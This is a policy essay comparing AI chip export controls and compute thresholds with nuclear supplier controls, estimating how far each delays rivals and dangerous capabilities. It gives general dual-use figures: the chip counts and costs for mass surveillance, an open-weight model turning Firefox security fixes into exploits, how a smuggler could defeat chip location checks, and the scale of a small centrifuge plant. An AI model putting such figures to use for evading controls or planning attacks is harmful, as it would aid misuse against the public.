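Frontier training is among the easier activities to control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can do a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. But a fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers' budgets grow. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, counting only notable models that companies announce. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ training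 operations by the end of 2028.

The lowest limit in a detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would ban clusters outside monitored facilities from having more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. They wanted a limit low enough to make cheating difficult but high enough that ordinary people would not break it by accident. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a cluster this small "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

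A few hundred chips in one place is a more plausible limit where cloud companies cooperate and sales records are good. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses a similar figure, about 760 H100s. The limit could be far higher where the owner is hiding the chips, since 50,000 chips seemed to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres.

Strict limits also encourage evasion. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops in 2023, warned that developers might move training to scattered or less advanced chips. They compared this to splitting bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. To prevent this kind of evasion, the draft treaty counts chips in different places as one cluster if fast connections link them.

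### The main thresholds in chips and dollars

Most thresholds count the total operations in a training run. The table converts them into H100s, using Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, and a rental price of $4 an hour per chip.

| Operations | Where the threshold appears | H100s for a three-month run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 1–2 | $11,000 |
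| 10²³ | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models; 2023 US order: reporting for biological models | 13 | $110,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on training | 130 | $1.1 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 1,300 | $11 million |
| 10²⁶ | 2023 US order: reporting; California's SB 53 of 2025 | 13,000 | $110 million |

These costs are low estimates, because they leave out failed runs and experiments, and because many developers use their chips less efficiently than assumed here. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed 40 per cent efficiency, which would raise every figure by a quarter.

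The two governments' thresholds trigger obligations but don't forbid anything. A company that crosses the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The US order required companies to report to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It also covered any data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development, mentions the same figure for clusters and 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for training.

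A cluster just under the November rule's limit could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. That is six times what the draft treaty would allow, but below the EU's threshold.

Algorithmic progress makes any fixed limit less useful over time. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, they could train it within a year once the requirement had fallen 200-fold, which takes 2.3 years at *g* = 10 and 4.8 years at *g* = 3. To prevent this, an authority would have to keep lowering its limit, going from sixteen chips to one in 14 months at *g* = 10 or two and a half years at *g* = 3. Scher and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could, or should, monitor them, so their treaty restricts research as well as chips.

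### Narrow models

Public discussion of AI's costs focuses on the largest models, and Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026) says this focus can be misleading. Many harmful uses need only a narrow model, and some of the best-known examples took very little compute.

Microsoft's VALL-E can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was trained on 16 Nvidia V100s, whose combined rated speed is about that of two H100s. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, took 150,000 A100-hours to train, according to the technical summary its developers released with it. That equals about 47,000 H100-hours, so 16 H100s could do it in four months.

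Target recognition on a drone relies on object detection, which means finding and labelling things in a picture. In *You Only Look Once* (2016), Redmon, Divvala and colleagues spent about a week on the first stage of training an object detector. The trained detector processed 45 images a second on one gaming chip, and chips small enough for a drone are now at least as fast. A military system needs suitable pictures and has to cope with camouflage and bad weather, but a shortage of data-centre chips would not stop anyone from building such a system.

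Biological models vary more in how much compute they take to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, trained for about eleven days on chips equivalent to eight H100s (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). ESM3, a much larger model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2025). Chemistry models can be small too. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues needed less than six hours on a company's own server to show that a drug-discovery model could be misused to suggest toxic molecules. Suggesting a molecule or protein is much easier than making it.

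| Model | Training, in H100-hours | Rental cost of training | Chips to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2,100 | $8,000 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion | 47,000 | $190,000 | 1 gaming chip |
| ESM3, largest version | 300,000 | $1.2 million | 1 H200 |

Only ESM3 would be hard to train on a hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, where it would take about two years. Anyone can also download AlphaFold 2 and Stable Diffusion already trained. Chip controls therefore don't meaningfully delay most narrow models. Biological and chemical weapons still require laboratory skills, materials and equipment, but someone who wants to fake a voice faces hardly any other obstacles.

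The 2023 US order partly accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, a thousandth of its general threshold. But 13 H100s can perform that many operations in three months. An honest company would report such a run if the law required it, but an authority has little chance of catching a group that keeps its run secret.

### General models that are hard to train and easy to run

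General models that help with hacking or pathogens take far more compute to train. Wani and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o took 28 million H100-hours, almost 600 times as much as Stable Diffusion. Other strong models have needed much less than GPT-4o. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, amounts that 500 to 650 H100s could complete in three months. Training a model that was close to the frontier in 2025 is therefore already near the limit of what an authority could detect.

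Running a model takes far less compute than training one. Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model fits on three H200 chips, which together rent for about $12 an hour.

Smaller models run on consumer hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 71 per cent and o1 scored 75.

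Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. If the pattern still holds, a model that matches the benchmark scores of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, should run on a gaming chip by April 2027. I expect matching Mythos's actual hacking ability to take longer, because small models tend to lose broad knowledge and a long attack requires keeping track of a lot of information.

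Larger open-weight models are already useful to attackers. Fasano and colleagues report that in September the US government's AI testing centre judged the full GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gave more detail on Epoch's Firefox test, in which the model turned newly published security fixes into attacks. The test covered all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

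The $1,000 price of each attack leaves out the preliminary work, which brought the cost of the whole Firefox project to over $100,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team spent about $100,000 more. The results show that compute is no longer much of an obstacle for an attacker with moderate funds, not that anyone with $1,000 can break into any program. At $4 an hour per chip, $1,000 rents about five chips for two days.

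Giving advice on pathogens would take even fewer chips, because one person can read only a limited number of answers. Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that when a model runs on someone's own hardware, nobody else can detect misuse or enforce its safeguards. They conclude that verification modelled on nuclear inspections is no longer enough.

### Capabilities that need chips in bulk

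A single request takes very little compute, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the total compute used to run a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Some harmful uses also require a lot of compute in total, so a shortage of chips can limit how much harm an actor does with a model it already has.

Surveillance of a small group needs too little compute to control. A model with 32 billion active parameters performs about 64 billion operations for each token it reads. If a person's messages and calls come to 10,000 tokens a day, an H100 working at 30 per cent of its 16-bit speed can read them in about two seconds. A secret police force watching a thousand dissidents would need one chip for 36 minutes a day. Watching a billion people would take about 25,000 chips running day and night. If controls cut the force's chips to 2,500,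 it would have to read a tenth as much or use a weaker model.

Even this limit is temporary, because the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has recently fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, the same surveillance would need only 2,800 chips after two years. Some of the work is already cheap. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* reports that recent models can turn tens of thousands of scanned pages into text for a few dozen dollars. At about a tenth of a cent per page, a billion pages would cost roughly $1 million.

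The compute needed for cyberattacks also depends on their scale. If one attack like those on Firefox takes five chips for two days, a state that wants to run 10,000 such attacks at once needs about 50,000 chips. Export controls can make that much harder, though they can't stop a state from running one attack.

A chip shortage may restrict automated AI research more than any other capability. In Greenblatt's model, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress to 35 per cent of its former speed if the number of researchers stays the same. If AI agents do the research, the same cut slows progress to 10 per cent of its former speed, because the agents need chips too and the cut reduces both the labour and the compute for experiments. Chip controls could therefore slow a rival more once AI does most of its research, if the rival has to make its own discoveries.

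### Is compute a poor proxy for danger?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker has argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her argument, the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, and thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it reasons for longer or tries each problem many times. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, causes a similar problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that improvements after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 per cent of the original compute.

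Newer models make the objection stronger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities. Abilities can also appear suddenly. GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped, so regulators can't assume that a model slightly below a threshold is only slightly less dangerous.

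Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter. A company can estimate a model's compute before training it, outsiders can check the figure without learning the company's secrets, and small developers are mostly exempt. A model that crosses the threshold then goes through tests of what it can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and says compute alone should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that thresholds are imperfect in any field, because most risks increase gradually while a threshold is a sharp cutoff.

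This is a good defence of the EU's rule. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some time on tests, and other laws can cover narrow models that fall below its threshold. MIRI points out that the obvious alternative, a threshold based on capabilities, also has a serious flaw, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists.

The defence works less well for chip controls, which have no second stage. If a group can train or run a dangerous model with fewer chips than the authorities can track, no test follows and nobody is required to report anything. Monitoring how people use models could cover some of this gap, and Ansari finds that cloud companies already have the basic technology for 15 of the 20 methods reviewed. But none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state running models on its own chips, and the methods are much less effective when a model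 runs on someone's home computer.

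## How long did nuclear supplier controls delay weapons programmes?

Nuclear exporters have restricted their sales since the 1970s, long enough to see how the programmes they obstructed turned out. Several governments still had no bomb when they lost a war, made a deal over their programme or lost interest in it. Supplier controls probably delayed some of these programmes by years, but so did bad management, and the two effects are hard to separate.

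### What the suppliers control

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium, now mostly by spinning uranium gas at high speed in centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and reprocessing plants extract it from the used fuel.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids members from supplying nuclear items to a state without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect how that state uses them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters, began almost immediately to work out which items the rule covered and on what terms members could sell them.

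In 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, a major supplier that was also outside the treaty. The group now has 48 member governments, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Its guidelines cover nuclear materials and equipment, as well as dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses (McGoldrick, *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*).

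The Nuclear Suppliers Group barely functioned for much of the time when countries were trying hardest to build bombs. It did not meet between 1978 and the 1990s, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Finally a Functional Regime* (2025), which summarises research by Ian Stewart. Members did not agree on a dual-use list until 1992, after inspectors discovered how much industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programme.

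### Why did later bomb projects take longer?

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts 17 serious attempts to build a nuclear bomb. He times each project from the leaders' decision to build a bomb until the first successful test, the first usable weapon if there was no test, or the point when the leaders gave up. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, and they took about 17 years on average.

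| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Bomb |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Bomb |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Bomb |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | Unresolved when Hymans wrote |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

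An average of 5, 18 and 29 years doesn't mean much, and it leaves out the seven projects that produced nothing. A fairer measure is the total years of effort per success. The early projects had one success for every 8 years of work and the later ones had one for every 53, so the success rate fell about sevenfold. This measure still counts a year of Libya's half-hearted programme the same as a year of the Manhattan Project, but the drop is too large for differences in effort to explain all of it.

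Hymans attributes little of the slowdown to export controls. In a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he points out that the slowdown was already under way in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections and export bans were weak. Lack of money doesn't explain it either, because the states that failed were, on average, richer per head at the start than those that succeeded. Hymans blames management. Scientists mostly made the technical decisions in the early projects, but most of the later ones were in countries where a strongman could overrule the engineers and promote flatterers.

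China is the hardest case for this theory, since it was poor and Mao Zedong distrusted experts. But the project was well run, and Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, protected its scientists from politics. The Soviet Union, a crucial supplier, withdrew its technical help in 1960, about halfway through the project. China still tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after it started and three years ahead of its original target.

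A programme's length is also a poor measure of its difficulty, because governments speed up and slow down on purpose. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, made the first attempt to model these decisions statistically for every weapons programme. Koch found that states with an independent nuclear agency were more likely to speed up their programmes, and states with weak civilian control of the military were less likely to.

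Koch titled a 2019 article on supplier controls *Frustration and Delay*, and the frustration may matter as much as the delay, because a leader who meets repeated obstacles has more occasions to reconsider. In later work, Koch argues that international constraints have made leaders see more disadvantages in continuing, and dates the most restrictive era from 1975, the year after India's test.

Other researchers have studied whether nuclear help speeds up the spread of weapons. Matthew Kroenig found that states were more likely to get the bomb if they had received sensitive help, such as enrichment technology or a weapon design. Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that civilian cooperation also made weapons programmes more likely. At a Carnegie Endowment event (2010), Kroenig said governments were especially worrying suppliers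 because they have the resources and expertise to get around export controls.

Nuclear help, and therefore refusing it, can seem more important than it was because governments that want a bomb also look harder for help. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that the link between civilian programmes and weapons is overstated, partly because a country with a civilian programme is easier to watch and has more to lose from sanctions. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) adds that the offer of civilian technology persuaded countries to join the NPT, so selling nothing to anyone might have led to more bombs.

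### Four countries that suppliers turned away

**Pakistan** decided to build a bomb in 1972. France agreed in 1976 to sell it a reprocessing plant, which could have provided plutonium, and backed out in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan had another route to a bomb. The engineer A. Q. Khan had learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company, and had come home with stolen designs at the end of 1975. Pakistan bought many of the parts abroad, often through third countries and middlemen. The Belfer Center also describes this practice in India and China.

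The time Pakistan took depends on which milestone is used. By Koch's timeline, it had weapons-grade uranium in 1983, after 11 years. Hymans puts the first usable weapons at 18 years, and the first test explosions came after 26. Much of the wait before the tests was deliberate. Civilian and military leaders agreed in 1989 to slow the programme because they thought they could already deter an attack, and possibly to reassure the United States.

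France's refusal to supply a reprocessing plant probably set back Pakistan's plutonium production by a decade or more. It delayed the bomb much less, and perhaps not at all, because the plant would have taken years to build and would have been under IAEA inspection. A. Q. Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Braun and Chyba call this second-tier proliferation, and warn that it undermines controls that rely on the original suppliers' restraint.

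**Iraq** started its secret project after Israel's 1981 bombing of a reactor that France was building there. Its engineers put much of their effort into electromagnetic separation, an extremely inefficient enrichment method that the United States had used in the 1940s and later made public. The method needed fewer restricted imports than centrifuges. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade, and Hymans reports that it produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

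Hymans attributes Iraq's slow progress to leaders who bullied and divided their scientists, but adds that the project became "abjectly dependent" on foreign suppliers who exploited it. Controls do the most damage to projects that depend on foreign suppliers. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also tried to make a single bomb from reactor fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union, and made almost no progress. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Whatever caused the slow progress, nine years was long enough to prevent a bomb, because Saddam Hussein started a war before the engineers could finish.

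**Libya** tried for 33 years to get nuclear weapons. It had few engineers and little industry, so it had to buy what it needed. Khan's network eventually sold it a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant and the plans for a bomb. Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. IAEA inspectors who came to collect the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates.

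The crates show that Libya lacked much more than parts. But it spent most of those 33 years without the parts, and by the time it had them, its government wanted sanctions lifted more than it wanted a bomb. If a supplier had sold Libya the same equipment in 1975, along with the engineers to run it, the programme might have ended differently.

**Brazil** agreed in 1975 to buy reactors and an enrichment plant from West Germany. The Netherlands, West Germany's partner in Urenco, objected to the export of centrifuges, so Brazil instead got an unproven process that forced uranium gas through curved nozzles and never became commercially useful. The Brazilian navy then developed its own centrifuges, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium. Being refused working centrifuges seems to have delayed Brazil by several years, the longest delay among these four cases that suppliers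 appear to have caused.

Brazil did not use the technology to build a bomb. Civilian rule returned in 1985, relations with Argentina improved, and the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Brazil may never have wanted a bomb very much. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Maximiano da Fonseca, navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

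### How much credit do the controls deserve?

Several causes of delay overlapped in Iran. It still had not built a bomb when American and Israeli forces bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, forty years after the start date Hymans gives for its programme. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* lists inspections, sabotaged imports, killings of scientists, sanctions and a shrinking black market among the reasons for its slow progress. Hymans adds that its best scientists probably had little enthusiasm for the job. Some of these causes depend on each other. A saboteur can tamper with imported parts only if the country has to buy them secretly abroad, so supplier controls may be partly responsible for the delays that sabotage caused.

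Volpe (2015) notes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that countries able to make fissile material have tended to choose to postpone or forgo the bomb, sometimes because the ability alone is useful in bargaining. If we measure delay only by counting years, we would record this restraint as slow progress.

Programmes that never started are missing from the count. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions look ineffective because researchers study the countries that defied them. Since the late 1970s, when the United States made its threat of sanctions credible, the threat has deterred most countries that depended on the United States from starting a programme. Supplier controls could have deterred countries too, since a government that expects suppliers to refuse it may decide not to try. The two effects are hard to tell apart, because American sanctions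 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both date from the mid-1970s, as a reviewer of Miller's later book says in an ISSF roundtable.

Researchers don't agree on which countries had weapons programmes. The dataset that Hymans started from lists Argentina as pursuing a bomb from 1978 to 1990. Hymans removed Argentina after studying the case in detail and concluding that it never had a weapons project.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, makes the strongest argument that controls achieved little. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) reviews the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for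 weapons*, cites Kemp as saying that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. According to MIT News, Kemp found that today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

Kemp makes an exception for Iraq and Libya, where Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his view that controls did add to internal weaknesses. Supplier controls seem to have slowed weak programmes that relied on imports, but to have done little against capable ones. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* indirectly supports the point about weak programmes. It reports that diverted civilian supplies played a prominent part in the known cases of proliferation, so those states evidently found it easier to buy or divert technology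 than to develop it.

Supplier controls therefore plausibly delayed weapons programmes by anywhere from almost nothing, in Pakistan, to several years in Brazil and possibly longer in Libya. Even the middle of that range is longer than the delay from chip controls to Chinese AI developers, for which the best guess is two to three months. Successful nuclear projects took about ten years longer after 1970 than before. If supplier controls caused only a tenth of that increase, they delayed the average successful project by a year, four to six times the best guess for chip controls.

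### The case for comparing chips with uranium

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject the nuclear model for AI overall but accept one important similarity, that both technologies depend on physical inputs few actors can make. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced model requires advanced chips. The chip supply is in some ways more concentrated, since dozens of countries export nuclear goods while most of the best AI chips depend on two companies, TSMC and ASML.

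Nuclear and chip controls also face similar political problems among suppliers. In the 1970s France and West Germany wanted to sell reactors, and offering sensitive technology helped them win orders. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that controls held when the great powers stopped suppliers from competing in this way. Chip controls need similar cooperation among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and they have to restrain companies that lose a great deal of money by complying. Smugglers of nuclear parts and chips both use front companies and route goods through third countries.

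The nuclear suppliers' rules did not cover dual-use goods until 1992. Iraq fully exploited that gap, yet the controls still contributed to Iraq's failure to build a weapon. Chip controls with loopholes can likewise cause some delay while governments close them. However, the nuclear suppliers had decades to fix their rules. BIS took a year to ban the A800 and H800, and at *g* = 10 the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in that time.

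### Why the nuclear delays lasted longer

The amount of fissile material in a bomb has changed little since 1945, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. However, Kemp's work shows that enriching uranium became much easier. The early American plants used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, although they supplied a whole arsenal rather than one bomb a year. Centrifuges later made it possible to enrich uranium in plants small enough to be hard to detect. This makes the history of nuclear technology somewhat like Toner's imagined case of a bomb that needs less uranium each year.

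Enrichment centrifuges improved slowly. *Tracking the technology*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that Urenco and its partners improved their centrifuges from at most one unit of enrichment work a year per machine to nearly 100 by 2004. If that took the 33 years since Urenco's founding in 1971, the number of machines needed for a given output fell by a factor of 1.15 a year, or about 13 per cent. With *g* = 1.15 in the delay formula, a tenfold shortage of machines would last more than 16 years, compared with one year for compute, where *g* = 10. The best centrifuges also use advanced carbon fibre, which a state under export controls would struggle to get, so its own centrifuges probably improved even more slowly.

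In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because enriched uranium is a bottleneck that is hard to get around. They expect AI non-proliferation to gain a few months at most, and warn that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it.

Knowing how to make a bomb is also much less useful than having a copy of an AI model, because the copied weights are already the finished product. Khan had Urenco's designs at the end of 1975, but Pakistan didn't make weapons-grade uranium with them until 1983. Libya had designs and equipment but never made any. Klyman and Piliero add that reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed.

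Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A country can run power stations on imported low-enriched fuel without enriching or reprocessing any itself, so suppliers can sell it a reactor and refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. AI chips offer no similar way to separate uses. A cluster that trains a model to design medicines can also train one that helps with toxins, so a control on chips has to block both.

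AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also argues that a first bomb changes a country's position overnight, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees. This is a good objection when the goal is to keep a rival behind the frontier. It is weaker when the goal is to delay a fixed capability, since a group that can get reliable help with a pathogen is in a very different position from one that can't. The same article calls the nuclear regime an export cartel, and says a cartel works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. On that view, chip controls provide a temporary delay, which ends as China learns to make its own chips.

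Hymans's explanation of the slowdown also weakens the case for chip controls. If later bomb projects failed mainly because dictators mismanaged them, their failure is weak evidence of what export controls can do to a well-run company. DeepSeek and Moonshot are run more like Nie's bomb project than Saddam Hussein's, and they have already produced strong models with less compute than their American competitors.

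The biggest difference between nuclear and chip controls may be how much people want the technology. Most countries never tried to build a bomb, and six of the ten that started after 1970 gave up, which is why long delays were useful. Those ten projects total 159 years of effort, or about one abandonment for every 26 years of effort. At that rate, a ten-year delay gives about a 30 per cent chance that a programme ends before it succeeds, and a three-month delay gives about 1 per cent. These estimates are too optimistic for a state's AI programme, because AI earns money and helps run the economy, and no major government shows any sign of giving it up.

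## What would lengthen the delay?

Most proposals for strengthening chip controls would add a month or two to today's delay. Larger gains would require years of controls on chipmaking, an end to copying, or limits on AI research. The table gives rough estimates from the delay formula at *g* = 10, for an actor whose compute does not grow. The best guess for today's delay is two to three months for Chinese developers, and a tenfold shortfall would cause a 12-month delay.

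| Measure | What it changes | Added to today's delay | Added to a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End all smuggling | Shortfall | 1 month | 1 month |
| End renting abroad | Shortfall | 2 months | 2 months |
| Hold growth in domestic chip output to 30% a year instead of 100%, for four years | Compute growth | up to 9 months | up to 9 months |
| Block distillation | Copying | up to 6 months | up to 6 months |
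| Keep half of new methods secret | Algorithmic progress | 1 month | 6 months |
| Halve the pace of algorithmic progress | Algorithmic progress | 2–3 months | 12 months |

Cutting an actor's chips by a given percentage adds the same number of months no matter how few it had before. Slowing algorithmic progress lengthens the whole delay proportionally, so it adds few months when chip controls are weak and many when they are strict. At *g* = 3, each of the first four measures would add about twice as many months.

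### Fewer chips

The estimates for smuggling and renting assume that China loses all the chips it gets that way. Better enforcement would achieve less, because chips already in China would keep working and companies that lost rented chips would look for others.

Location checks could make smuggling harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that prove where they are by replying to trusted servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, since a smuggler who extracts the key can send the reply from somewhere else. Inspectors could instead visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras behind. This requires no new technology, but the host country would have to allow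 it.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate chip shipment tracking as ready to use but put on-chip location checks in their lowest readiness category. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett proposes that new chips stop working unless their location is verified. He also wants governments to steer small buyers towards renting, which would keep chips in a few large data centres.

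Better enforcement is cheap by the industry's standards. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a proposal to spend $57 million on enforcement, including $12 million for a chip registry and random inspections.

Controls on equipment and memory work more slowly. The four years of slower growth in the table would leave a country with 18 per cent of the chip output it would otherwise have. If it had no other source of chips, it would take nine months to make up this 5.6-fold shortfall at *g* = 10. Stopping the smuggling of memory would delay a project that relied on Huawei chips by only about a week, because smuggled memory probably goes into less than 5 per cent of the compute Huawei makes in 2026.

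### Two forecasts of what strict controls could do

In 2025 the AI Futures Project predicted that China would lag the United States by three to six months through 2028. It estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, and expected those shares to change little through 2027. The forecast lag is short because the group assumed that China would start gathering two-thirds of its chips into one national project in 2026. That project would have 10 per cent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. That gap gives a lag of two to four months at *g* = 10, or four to eight months at *g* = 3.

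The group also expected China to make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could postpone Chinese chip independence to the late 2030s.

The forecast of the lag has held up fairly well so far. Most measurements in 2026 range from three to ten months, and those for cybersecurity from four to seven. But China does not seem to have concentrated its chips as the group assumed, since the largest clusters with public estimates hold about 3 per cent of its compute. Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier in other ways, including distillation.

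It is too early to test the forecast of chip independence, but the 2026 data suggest that China is still far from it. In an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17-fold in 2027. But postponing independence by five years would delay a dangerous capability by less than that, because one well-supplied project using only Chinese chips could probably reach the capability within about two years of its first appearance.

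Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that the United States would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the leading companies' compute differed by the same factor, the formula would give a lag of 12 months at *g* = 10 and 26 months at *g* = 3, so the claim is plausible, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Part of that lead already exists. If the current lag is four to seven months, the policies would add five to 20 months.

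### Protecting models and methods

Securing a model's weights against theft preserves any remaining delay, but only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. Companies can probably keep criminals out, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, doubts that they can keep out a well-resourced state.

If distillation would cut the compute needed to a third, blocking it adds about six months to the delay at *g* = 10. The real gain may be smaller, since American safeguards seem to have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5 by only about a month.

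*Agreements Have a Clock* compares keeping methods secret with restricting hardware. In its model, a follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's methods. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. Halving the rate at which methods spread would add 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter would add 1.5.

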